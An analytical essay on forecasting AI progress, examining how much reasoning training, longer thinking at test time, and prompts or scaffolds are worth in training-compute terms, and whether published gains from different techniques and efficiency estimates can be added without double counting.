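When Epoch AI collected published estimates of software progress in February 2026, the only one for reasoning models was still Ho and Berg's 10x. Epoch also found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. Evidence on later models is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns the speed of progress.

Some evidence suggests that the gain has grown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. By September, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models were gaining 14 points a year on its index, and the best non-reasoning models 6. o1 was about 8 points above the non-reasoning trend at its release. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic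 released in June 2026, is about 19 points above the same trend extended to that date.

The 19 points can't all be attributed to reasoning training. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning trend after February 2025 is an extrapolation. Companies also changed several things over the same few months, including the amount of reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. However, it had only about a year of earlier data, so a change would have been hard to detect.

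The acceleration may also have begun before reasoning models were released. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024 on the index, five months before o1-preview. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, places the change in time horizons in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in chains of thought are on the faster trend. Epoch AI, however, dates that change to October 2024, which fits reasoning models much better. Dates estimated from so few models can easily move by several months, but something other than reasoning training may have started the acceleration.

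Direct comparisons have become harder because the predecessors have changed. The table uses Epoch AI's index scores for four plausible pairs.

| Without reasoning training | Reasoning model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (129.4) | o1 (142.7) | 13.3 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.3) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) | 7.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 6.6 points |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (139.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | 5.7 points |

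Each score is uncertain by a few points, so the order of the last three means little. The labels in the first column are also increasingly doubtful. Ho and Berg point out that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, so V3, the "before" model, already had some of the benefit of reasoning training. Alibaba's Qwen3 Instruct scores higher than GPT-4.5 and, despite its name, counts as a reasoning model under Epoch AI's rule. A small difference in such a pair may mean only that both models have learned to reason.

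Researchers have also moved reasoning into pretraining. *Front-Loading Reasoning* adds reasoning examples to it, and *RLP* (2025) adds reinforcement learning. In one of the *RLP* experiments, adding reinforcement learning raised a model's average score from 42.8% to 61.3% before any post-training, and the usual post-training then raised it to 68.1%. An analyst who compared the model before and after post-training would credit reasoning with 7 points and miss the 18 gained during pretraining.

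Reasoning training also now takes substantial compute. Ord describes a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggested that reinforcement learning had taken as much compute as the initial training. If such a model matches one with ten times its initial training compute, only 5x comes from the method, because the model's total training compute was already twice the initial amount. A forecaster who counted the full 10x as unhobbling, on top of all the physical compute, would count that doubling (0.3 OOMs) twice.

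On the other hand, developers have probably become better at reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that it has become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, largely through better and more varied training tasks. The ratio of 10 to 20 in output length is also out of date. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December.

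Ho and Berg's 10x therefore still holds as a rough estimate for the first reasoning models on tests that suited them. Repeating their calculation for a 2026 model would mean extrapolating the curve far beyond its data. Claude Fable 5 scores 25 points above GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring model that Epoch AI lists as non-reasoning, which is three times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used five times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and each further gain of that size also took five times as much, a non-reasoning model would need 125 times GPT-4.5's compute to match Claude Fable 5. Nobody has trained a model of that size without reasoning training, so the figure can't be checked.

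## Trading thinking time for training compute

The early reasoning models wrote answers 20 to 60 times as long as their predecessors'. Aschenbrenner's largest conversion in *Situational Awareness* is for a much bigger increase. He suggests that 4 OOMs (10,000 times) more test-time compute "might be equivalent" to 3 OOMs more pretraining compute.

### From hundreds of tokens to millions

Aschenbrenner treats each token as a word of a person's inner monologue. He assumes people think at about 100 tokens a minute and work 40 hours a week. The table applies his assumptions to round numbers.

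| Tokens | Time at 100 tokens a minute | Aschenbrenner's description | Test-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 minutes | a few minutes | starting point |
| 3,000 | 30 minutes | half an hour | +1 OOM |
| 30,000 | 5 hours | half a workday | +2 OOMs |
| 300,000 | 50 hours | a workweek | +3 OOMs |
| 3 million | 500 hours, or about 12 weeks | multiple months | +4 OOMs |

The arithmetic is fine if compute rises in proportion to tokens. A model with N parameters uses roughly 2N operations per token, so 10,000 times as many tokens take about 10,000 times as much compute. (Looking back over a long text adds to this.)

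Aschenbrenner says that the models of 2024 could not think for that long because they eventually went off track or got stuck. He adds in a footnote that they would need a new kind of training, since the internet contains few records of someone's complete train of thought over a month. The 3 OOMs are therefore the possible gain from longer thinking if that training succeeded.

The table also treats thinking longer about a problem and doing a bigger job as the same thing. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two as reasons why models now use so much more compute per task. No amount of extra training would let a model write a 20,000-line program in 300 tokens, so a job like that has no equivalent in training compute. The conversion makes sense only for the part of a long run spent thinking harder about the same problem,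 and Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how large that part is.

### The exchange rate in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 Hex agents using AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the agent searches a tree of possible continuations and runs the network at every node, so a bigger tree takes more test-time compute.

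The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents at different stages of training and calculated an Elo rating for each by having them play each other, with 1,024 games per pair. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones set perfect play at zero and measured how far each agent fell short of it.

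Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes on the 9×9 board to study the trade-off. An agent with ten times more training compute could play equally well with about 15 times less test-time compute. A factor of 15 is 1.18 OOMs, which Aschenbrenner rounds to 1.2 and uses to get 3.3 OOMs, rounded down to 3.

The rounding is cautious, but the estimate extrapolates well beyond Jones's experiments. Going from 1 to 512 nodes is 2.7 OOMs, well short of 4. The agents had also trained with a 64-node search, so the largest search was only eight times the size used in training. The agents were also tiny, with training on the largest board capped at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a hundred million times less than GPT-4's training compute.

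Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the Hex experiment for Epoch AI and found that the exchange rate changes with the agent's strength. For weak agents, it took a little over 1.6 OOMs of test-time compute to replace 1 OOM of training compute. For strong agents, 1.1 OOMs of test-time compute replaced 1.6 OOMs of training compute. At perfect play, no further trade was possible. At these rates, 4 OOMs of test-time compute would replace between 2.5 and 5.8 OOMs of training compute, but neither figure is usable because the trade never covered more than about 1.6 OOMs of either kind. Even in Hex, 4 OOMs of search did not replace 3 OOMs of training.

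Jones had expected test-time compute to be a poor substitute for training, and suggests that it works so well because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions. The same could be true of a language model, which can work on one proof without getting better at proofs in general.

But Hex is unusually well suited to search. Its rules settle who has won, every relevant fact is on the board, and ordinary code keeps track of the search tree, so a mistake on one branch doesn't spoil the others. A language model usually has to judge its own steps, and may build on an early mistake for thousands of tokens. It may also lack a fact that it can't work out by thinking. With tools, though, it can look the fact up or run an experiment, which a Hex agent can't, so the rate for language could be better or worse than for Hex.

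### Exchange rates for language models

Villalobos and Atkinson also looked at language models. From data on several techniques, they estimated how much test-time compute one could usefully add to a model like GPT-4, and how much training compute it would replace.

| Kind of task | Extra test-time compute | Training compute replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need particular facts or skills | 1–2 OOMs | about 1 OOM |
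| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that break into easier parts | 2–3 OOMs | about 2 OOMs |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 5–6 OOMs | 3–4 OOMs |

Only tasks whose answers are easy to check reach 3 OOMs, and Villalobos and Atkinson saw this only in coding problems and formal proofs. They had low confidence in the estimate because they extrapolated over twice the range of their data and because an easier maths benchmark had levelled off. When a coding model could make many attempts but submit only ten, 1.45 OOMs of test-time compute replaced about 1 OOM of training compute, and further attempts eventually stopped helping.

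A research project lasting months requires a lot of step-by-step reasoning, and its results are rarely easy to check, so about 2 OOMs seems the better match. However, they thought combining techniques could save 2 to 3 OOMs on such tasks, and Aschenbrenner's figure is at the top of that range.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that, at equal total compute, a small model with more test-time compute could beat one 14 times its size on problems the small model could already sometimes solve. Adapting the method to the difficulty of each problem was over four times as efficient as picking the best of many attempts, so the exchange rate between test-time and training compute depends partly on how skillfully the search is set up.

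The most extreme result comes from *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), in which a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion, a gap of 2.6 OOMs, on a set of competition maths problems. The search relied on a separate model trained to score individual steps of reasoning, and few research projects have a reliable scorer of that kind. The best search method depended on the scorer, the model and the problem.

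*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent rate, based on the best-scoring models at each level of training compute. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 OOMs, which is almost exactly the rate in Hex.

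The match may be a coincidence. The models came from different developers and different years, and if those with more compute also had better training methods, the extra tokens made up for more than 1 OOM of effective compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, released on the same day, make a cleaner comparison. The larger model took nine times as much training compute. No single exchange rate fits both of the benchmarks they were tested on, because the larger model gained about five times as many points per extra token on a test of scientific programming, while the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench.

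Ord's essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that 1 OOM of test-time compute is worth 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining. Four OOMs would then be worth 2 to 4, with Aschenbrenner's 3 in the middle. But Ord's range draws on the same two studies of Hex and other trade-offs, and he limits it to "the current margins". It therefore applies to the next step up in thinking time, and the fourth OOM might be worth much less.

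### Where longer runs stop helping

By 2026 researchers could test much longer runs directly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. When a run outgrew the model's context, the model summarised its earlier work and carried on. The table compares their token budget with the usual one, or with the top of the usual range. The last column divides the gain by the budget increase in OOMs.

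| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Average gain | Gain per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 |
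| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. To convert these numbers into training compute, we would also need to know how much another OOM of training adds on each benchmark, which McFadyen and colleagues didn't measure. But on HealthBench the models had 2.8 OOMs more tokens and gained almost nothing, so the longer runs were worth close to zero OOMs of training compute, unless extra training is nearly useless on that benchmark too.

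On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off first, while newer models generally kept improving for longer, so models have been getting better at using long runs, as Aschenbrenner expected. However, these token budgets count what a model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads much of its context at every step, so a budget of ten million tokens includes far less than ten million tokens of new thought.

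Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, asked whether a long run is any better than starting afresh. They ran four commercial agents, including Claude Code and Codex, for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems in which every attempt gets a numerical score. Their yardstick was independent sampling, which means solving the problem from scratch many times and keeping the best attempt. The best of ten attempts beats a single new attempt ten times out of eleven, so each tenfold increase in compute is worth exactly 400 Elo points. (Jones had noticed a similar pattern in Hex, where an agent with twice the compute of its opponent won about two-thirds of the games.)

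At first, several agents improved faster than the yardstick because they could build on their earlier work. They later slowed, and at the largest budgets all four agents were below it in the combined results. They were still improving, but each would have gained more from a fresh start. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens between three separate runs scored 264 Elo points higher than one long run and 355 higher than ten short ones.

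Liu and colleagues also compared agents with human entrants in a programming contest. The agents' performance levelled off within runs of up to 72 hours, while the ten best people kept improving for days and overtook them. This casts some doubt on the token table, which equates millions of tokens with months of human work, because people learn about a problem as they work on it and the agents seem to have learned much less.

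There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add a term for the number of attempts, k, to the usual formula for loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

More attempts shrink the last term towards zero but don't change the errors from limited parameters (N) and limited training text (D). Under this formula, sampling can replace some training, but only until the last term is negligible. Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with under 1 billion parameters, so the constants may not apply to large models. They also found that a developer who plans to sample heavily should train a smaller model on more text, so the exchange rate depends partly on how much sampling the developer planned for.

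### When nobody can check the answer

Roberts and colleagues count a problem as solved if at least one attempt is right. That is reasonable for a proof that software can verify, but for most other work, someone has to pick out the right attempt.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this matters by telling models, in half of the runs, whether each submitted answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 and 12.7 points) and not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks. The scoring helped even the runs without feedback somewhat, because it gave credit for any correct submission. When only the first or the last submission counted, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

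Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when the check on a model's answers is imperfect, more attempts can raise accuracy only so far. Suppose a model writes a correct program 20% of the time and a wrong one that passes the tests 5% of the time. If it keeps trying until something passes, the result is correct in 20 cases out of 25, or 80%. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise that figure, so the model can never match a stronger one that is right 85% of the time on its first try. On two sets of coding problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more of these false passes. When they penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

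Maths has the same problem. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that some solutions accepted by automatic marking failed when marked by hand, and that more sampling did not close the gap between the two methods. The share of false passes also rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. This makes the conversion less reliable on hard problems, where one would most want to replace a bigger model with longer thinking.

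### Paying at every use

Even a favourable exchange rate between thinking time and training compute doesn't account for who pays and how often. Ord finds that reasoning models gain mostly from longer answers, and concludes that this longer thinking has to be paid for again with each question. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but having more customers doesn't make longer thinking cheaper.

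By Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, training GPT-3 took as much compute as generating about a trillion tokens. That equals about 330,000 runs of 3 million tokens each, or over 3 billion answers of 300 tokens each.

Ord also doubts that more reinforcement learning can replace longer thinking. He compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1. On a set of competition maths problems, 100 times more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Because each tenfold increase in training raised the score about half as much, training would need to increase about 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more thinking.

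In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that users must pay for them. But it estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Epoch AI also questions the factor of 10,000. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. In a separate, much smaller experiment, a better reinforcement-learning method more than doubled the slope.

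The fall in cost is well supported, but its speed is uncertain. Epoch AI's FrontierMath example shows a threefold fall in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Ruiloba Portilla gets a median of 73-fold a year for running a popular collection of benchmarks. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate large ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle, so benchmark-based estimates may overstate the fall in price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a fixed score has dropped very quickly, but adds that much of the progress at the frontier required more expensive models. The newest abilities can therefore stay expensive while older ones get cheaper. Prices may not fall smoothly either. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing capacity is likely if current trends continue, which would raise the price of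 long agent runs in particular.

Redwood Research disputes the worry about cost on different grounds, arguing that bills have risen because models now complete longer tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person. It estimates that for tasks a model completes half the time, the model costs roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and that this share has not risen. That leaves a lot of room to spend more on inference, although someone still has to check which attempts failed.

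### A run 100 times longer

Suppose a model writes 30,000 tokens for a task at $10 per million tokens, for a total of 30 cents. Using 100 times as many tokens raises the cost to $30 and, by Aschenbrenner's table, takes the model from half a day of thought to about three months.

At Jones's rate of 1.2 OOMs of thinking for 1 OOM of training compute, the extra 2 OOMs of thinking are worth 1.7 OOMs of training compute. At 2 OOMs for 1, the bottom of Ord's range, they are worth 1 OOM. The developer could instead train a bigger model that does as well in 30,000 tokens. Assume that the original training run cost $100 million and that training costs rise in proportion to compute. Assume also that the developer scales parameters and training text equally, so the price per token rises with the square root of training compute.

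| | 2 OOMs for 1 | 1.2 OOMs for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that matches the longer run | 10x (1 OOM) | 46x (1.7 OOMs) |
| Cost per task with the longer run | $30 | $30 |
| Cost per task with the bigger model | $0.95 | $2.04 |
| Extra cost of training | $0.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Number of tasks at which the two cost the same | 31 million | 162 million |

A company that needs a few thousand research projects a year would choose the longer run at either rate, while one that answers hundreds of millions of questions a day would train the bigger model. Ord's point about cost is therefore strongest for products with many users and weakest for an AI lab that uses its best model on its own research. Villalobos and Atkinson expected AI companies to do their own research with versions of their models that were too expensive to sell widely.

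If costs fall as fast as Epoch AI estimates, the $30 result would cost $3 to $6 after one year and $0.30 to $1.20 after two. Much of that saving would come from newer models that reach the same answer with fewer tokens. The longer run would still be worth 1 or 1.7 OOMs for the original model, but a newer model might gain much less from the same 100-fold increase.

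## Whether the gains can be added together

Adding two gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs) means multiplying their effective-compute factors. This is right only if each technique helps as much with the other as without it, both help with the same tasks, and both gains hold at the model size in question.

An early argument for combining gains in this way comes from a case that meets these conditions. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training a model to match the image classifier AlexNet took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. Over the same years, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient. A better chip makes every operation cheaper, whichever algorithm it runs, so the cost of matching AlexNet would have fallen by a factor of 44 × 11, or about 480. Both gains apply to one fixed task, and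 neither changes the size of the other. The reasons for multiplying gains are much weaker for prompts, tuning and scaffolds.

### Techniques that overlap or depend on each other

Some techniques fix the same mistakes. A reasoning model already writes out its steps, so a prompt that asks for them adds little, and multiplying the two gains would give too high a total. Other techniques work better together. A scaffold that gives a model tools helps more if the model has been tuned to use them, so multiplying gains from separate tests could give too low a total.

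Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer with the older LSTM, also measured interactions, though only between changes to initial training. They took a small modern transformer and put back older versions of four components one at a time, including its activation function and its way of encoding word order. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The four results multiply to a gain of 3.55x for the modern design, but when they put back all four older components at once, the measured gain was only 1.33x. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate results imply a gain of 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

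They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one part from a system designed around it can therefore exaggerate the part's contribution.

Published gains for prompts and scaffolds usually come from the opposite experiment, in which researchers add one technique to a plain model. If the techniques work better together, the results of that experiment understate the combined gain, so the shortfall that Gundlach and colleagues found may not carry over to unhobbling. The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the four changes together were worth 2.7x.

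There is little direct evidence on whether gains from prompts and scaffolds add together. Lifland and colleagues found one useful case, on HotpotQA, where ReAct alone added 9 points to GPT-3.5's score, LATS alone added 39, and the two together added 49. The rate used earlier for this test, which is uncertain, was 15 points per OOM. At that rate, the separate gains are 4x and 400x, or 1,600x when multiplied, and the combined gain is about 1,850x. They had expected LATS to make ReAct nearly redundant, though they think HotpotQA may suit scaffolds unusually well.

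Measuring gains in percentage points can make techniques look as if they overlap when they don't. The debugging scaffold LDB added 9.1 points to the score of GPT-3.5's own programs, but only 3.6 points to that of programs written with Reflexion, which already scored 91.5%. On a logistic curve, the two gains correspond to almost the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute.

### Gains on different tasks

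Suppose a calculator gives a model a 10x gain in effective compute on arithmetic and none on history, and a search engine does the reverse. A model with both tools gains 10x on each subject, not the 100x that comes from multiplying the two gains. Adding the gains in OOMs gives the right total if we first average each one over the same set of tasks. With equal numbers of arithmetic and history questions, each tool averages 0.5 OOMs, and the two add up to 1 OOM, or 10x.

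Researchers rarely publish the results this would require, because they test different techniques on different benchmarks.

Algorithmic efficiency gains from better training text have the same problem. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's newer Qwen3. Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3. Hardly anyone wants that skill, but the example means that Qwen3's advantage in effective compute depends on the test.

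The effect could be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the contributions of better model designs and better training text since GPT-2. On what they call a naive interpretation of their result, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data.

### An attempt at a total

Lifland, Becker and Campos wanted to know how much a leaked or openly released model might improve as people added new techniques to it. To account for differences between tasks, they first converted each published gain into a guess at its value on an "average task". They then discounted each gain for overlap with the others.

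Within a category, such as prompting, they gave each new technique a composability exponent, which sets how much its gain multiplies with those already counted. They put few-shot prompts at 26x and chain of thought at 3x, with an exponent of 0.5, which gives 26 × 3^0.5 = 45x. An exponent of 1 would have given 78x, and 0 would have left the total at 26x. Retrieval got 0.2 because it resembles an earlier web-browsing tool. They gave majority voting 0.9 because they thought it worked almost independently of other methods.

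To combine the five categories, they sorted the category totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and applied a single constant, M = 0.6:

Total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

In OOMs, the largest gain counts in full, the next at 60%, the next at 36%, and so on. Three categories worth 100x, 30x and 10x would combine like this:

| Category gain | OOMs | Weight | OOMs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
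| 100x | 2.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 30x | 1.48 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 10x | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Total | 4.48 (30,000x) | | 3.25 (about 1,760x) |

The result depends on how one sorts techniques into categories. Two techniques worth 10x each make 2 OOMs if they share a category and have a composability of 1, but only 1.6 OOMs if they are in different categories. The formula also caps the total at 2.5 times the OOMs of the largest category, however many categories there are, because 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … approaches 2.5.

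Lifland and colleagues call the constant arbitrary. The cost of running many techniques at once was one reason to set it low, and the HotpotQA result was a reason to set it high. They tried a few combinations and chose 0.6 because it seemed about right. A line fitted to the resulting totals rises by 1 OOM a year. They also fitted lines for other constants they considered defensible. The last column below applies the formula to the final totals in their table of techniques, which are 169x, 161x, 45x, 44x and 16x.

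| Constant M | Trend, OOMs a year | Total by late 2023, OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 1 (plain multiplication) | not given | 8.9 |

The choice of constant therefore changes the trend by a factor of nearly three, and the total by more than 3 orders of magnitude, before accounting for uncertainty in the individual gains.

The inputs also have problems. The 169x total for data techniques includes a jump from 30x to 134x at an entry with a composability of zero, which should have left the running total unchanged. Without the jump, the category would end at 38x and the overall total at 4.3 OOMs instead of 4.7. Lifland and colleagues also meant to include only techniques that multiply running costs by 100 or less, but their table includes a verifier at 200x and LATS at about 160x.

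They considered several adjustments to the trend. Newer techniques use more compute per answer, so part of the rise comes from the extra compute rather than from better methods. But their list probably omits many techniques because nobody had measured a gain for them. They expected these errors to "roughly cancel out", though they did not quantify either. They also expected diminishing returns over a longer period, because a single base model can be improved only so far.

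They mainly conclude that the data are insufficient and that someone needs to run experiments. The most useful experiment would keep the base model fixed and test every combination of techniques on the same benchmarks. They found such evidence "surprisingly absent from published research literature". For long-term forecasts, they tentatively recommend tracking raw scores instead of compute-equivalent gains. Their estimate of 1 OOM a year is therefore best read as an illustration of what one set of guesses implies.

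### Rates that already include post-training

Even if we had a reliable total for post-training gains, we could safely add it only to a rate of algorithmic efficiency that excludes those gains, and several published rates include them.

The rate of about 3x a year that Ho and colleagues published in 2024 does leave it out, since it covers only initial training.

Ho and colleagues published a second rate in December 2025, based on the capability scores behind Epoch AI's index. They assume that

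capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the number of capability points that extra compute brings and b stands for the quality of the model's algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes. They then worked out b for every model and divided its yearly rise by k to get a rate in compute. The main result is 6x a year, with intervals that run from 2x to 50x depending on the model family. Benchmark scores reflect tuning as well as initial training, so this rate includes some gains from post-training.

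The highest estimate is by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher chose several score levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate across levels was 16x a year. A weighted average, using weights he chose, was 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

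This rate includes post-training gains because of how Scher measured scores and compute. He used each reasoning model's score at its highest thinking effort, but his compute figures generally cover only initial training and leave out reasoning training and longer thinking. The gains from both therefore appear as lower compute requirements. He considers the missing post-training compute too small to matter for most of the models.

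He also measures how fast other developers catch up with a level someone has already reached. They can do this partly by training small models on a larger model's output, which makes an existing ability cheaper but doesn't extend the abilities of the best models, which are the subject of Aschenbrenner's forecast.

| Estimate | Rate a year | OOMs a year | Measure | Post-training gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
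| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 0.5 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | left out |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x (2x to 50x) | 0.8 | Capability scale from many benchmarks | partly included |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x (2x to 50x) | 1 | Judgement from published estimates | included |
| Scher | 16x to 60x | 1.2 to 1.8 | Catching up on a benchmark index, 2023–2025 | included |

None of these rates is precise. In Scher's data, progress ranged from 2x a year at one score level to 30,000x at another. The 30,000x figure comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with perhaps a tenth of the compute. A commenter objected that the method is unreliable because its results vary so much, and that newer models are more likely to have reasoning training, which shifts compute from training to use. Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress is 20x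 a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. The commenter agreed with him that 3x is too low once post-training is included.

Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models gives some idea of how much each training stage contributes. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven months after Qwen2.5-72B and used about a tenth of the training compute. The two base models had similar scores, so the tenfold saving came before post-training, though some of it may come from learning from larger models' output. After post-training, the newer model, which reasoned before answering, did much better than the older one.

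A forecaster who added the 1 OOM a year from Lifland and colleagues to Epoch AI's 10x a year would get 2 OOMs a year, but would count post-training twice. To count it once, the forecaster could combine the 3x a year for initial training with a separate rate for post-training. The only such rate Epoch AI knows of is also 3x a year, and comes from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Multiplying the two gives 9x a year, close to Epoch AI's best guess. But Anthropic calls its figure informal and gives no reasoning for it, so the agreement is weak evidence for that guess.

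Hardware can also be counted twice. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more, and the extra connections slow them to 40%. Its engineers get them back to 60%. They could call this a 1.5x improvement in algorithms, but an estimate of physical compute that assumes all the chips run at 60% already includes it.

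Byrnes also breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later, a factor of about 600. His rough guess is that 6x came from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from better use of the chips and 8x from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, by a combined 40x, or 1.6 OOMs. That is about 0.23 OOMs a year, half the rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2024. Counting the full 600x as algorithmic efficiency would wrongly include more than an OOM from cheaper hardware and better use of the chips.

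### Reasoning training as physical compute

Reasoning training creates another overlap when forecasters also count it as physical compute, as in the Grok 4 example. The overlap was small at first, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates with round figures. In its example, OpenAI spends $200 million on GPT-4.5's initial training and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, it could match that performance with $20 million of initial training and the same $2 million of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of 9.2, so nearly all of the 10x gain is a real saving.

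Counting the compute used in post-training reduces the gain, and reduces it more when post-training takes a larger share of the total. If a model performs as well as one with G times its initial training compute, and post-training takes a share s of its total compute, the net gain is G × (1 − s). A 10x gain becomes 9.9x when post-training takes 1% of the total, 5x when it takes half, and 1x, which is no gain, when it takes 90%. Better reasoning training may also raise G, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean a smaller net gain.

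Epoch AI expected post-training's share of training compute to grow quickly. In September 2025, it wrote that tripling post-training compute would soon be almost like tripling total training compute. It also estimated that GPT-5 was trained with less total compute than GPT-4.5. A forecast based on total compute alone would therefore have predicted a weaker model, but GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks.

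It isn't even clear what to count in the total gain. Developers can use a large model to write training text for a small one, or train the small one to imitate it. DistilBERT, an early example of imitation, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. If only DistilBERT's own training counts, copying BERT reduced the compute needed for roughly the same performance by about 30x. If BERT's training counts too, the combined compute is 103% of BERT's and there is no gain. The first figure is right for a company that already has the large model, but the second is more relevant to a forecast of the best models, since someone has to train the large model first.

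### Multipliers that change with scale

Multiplying gains from experiments of different sizes assumes that each holds at every size. The evidence against this is strongest for initial training.

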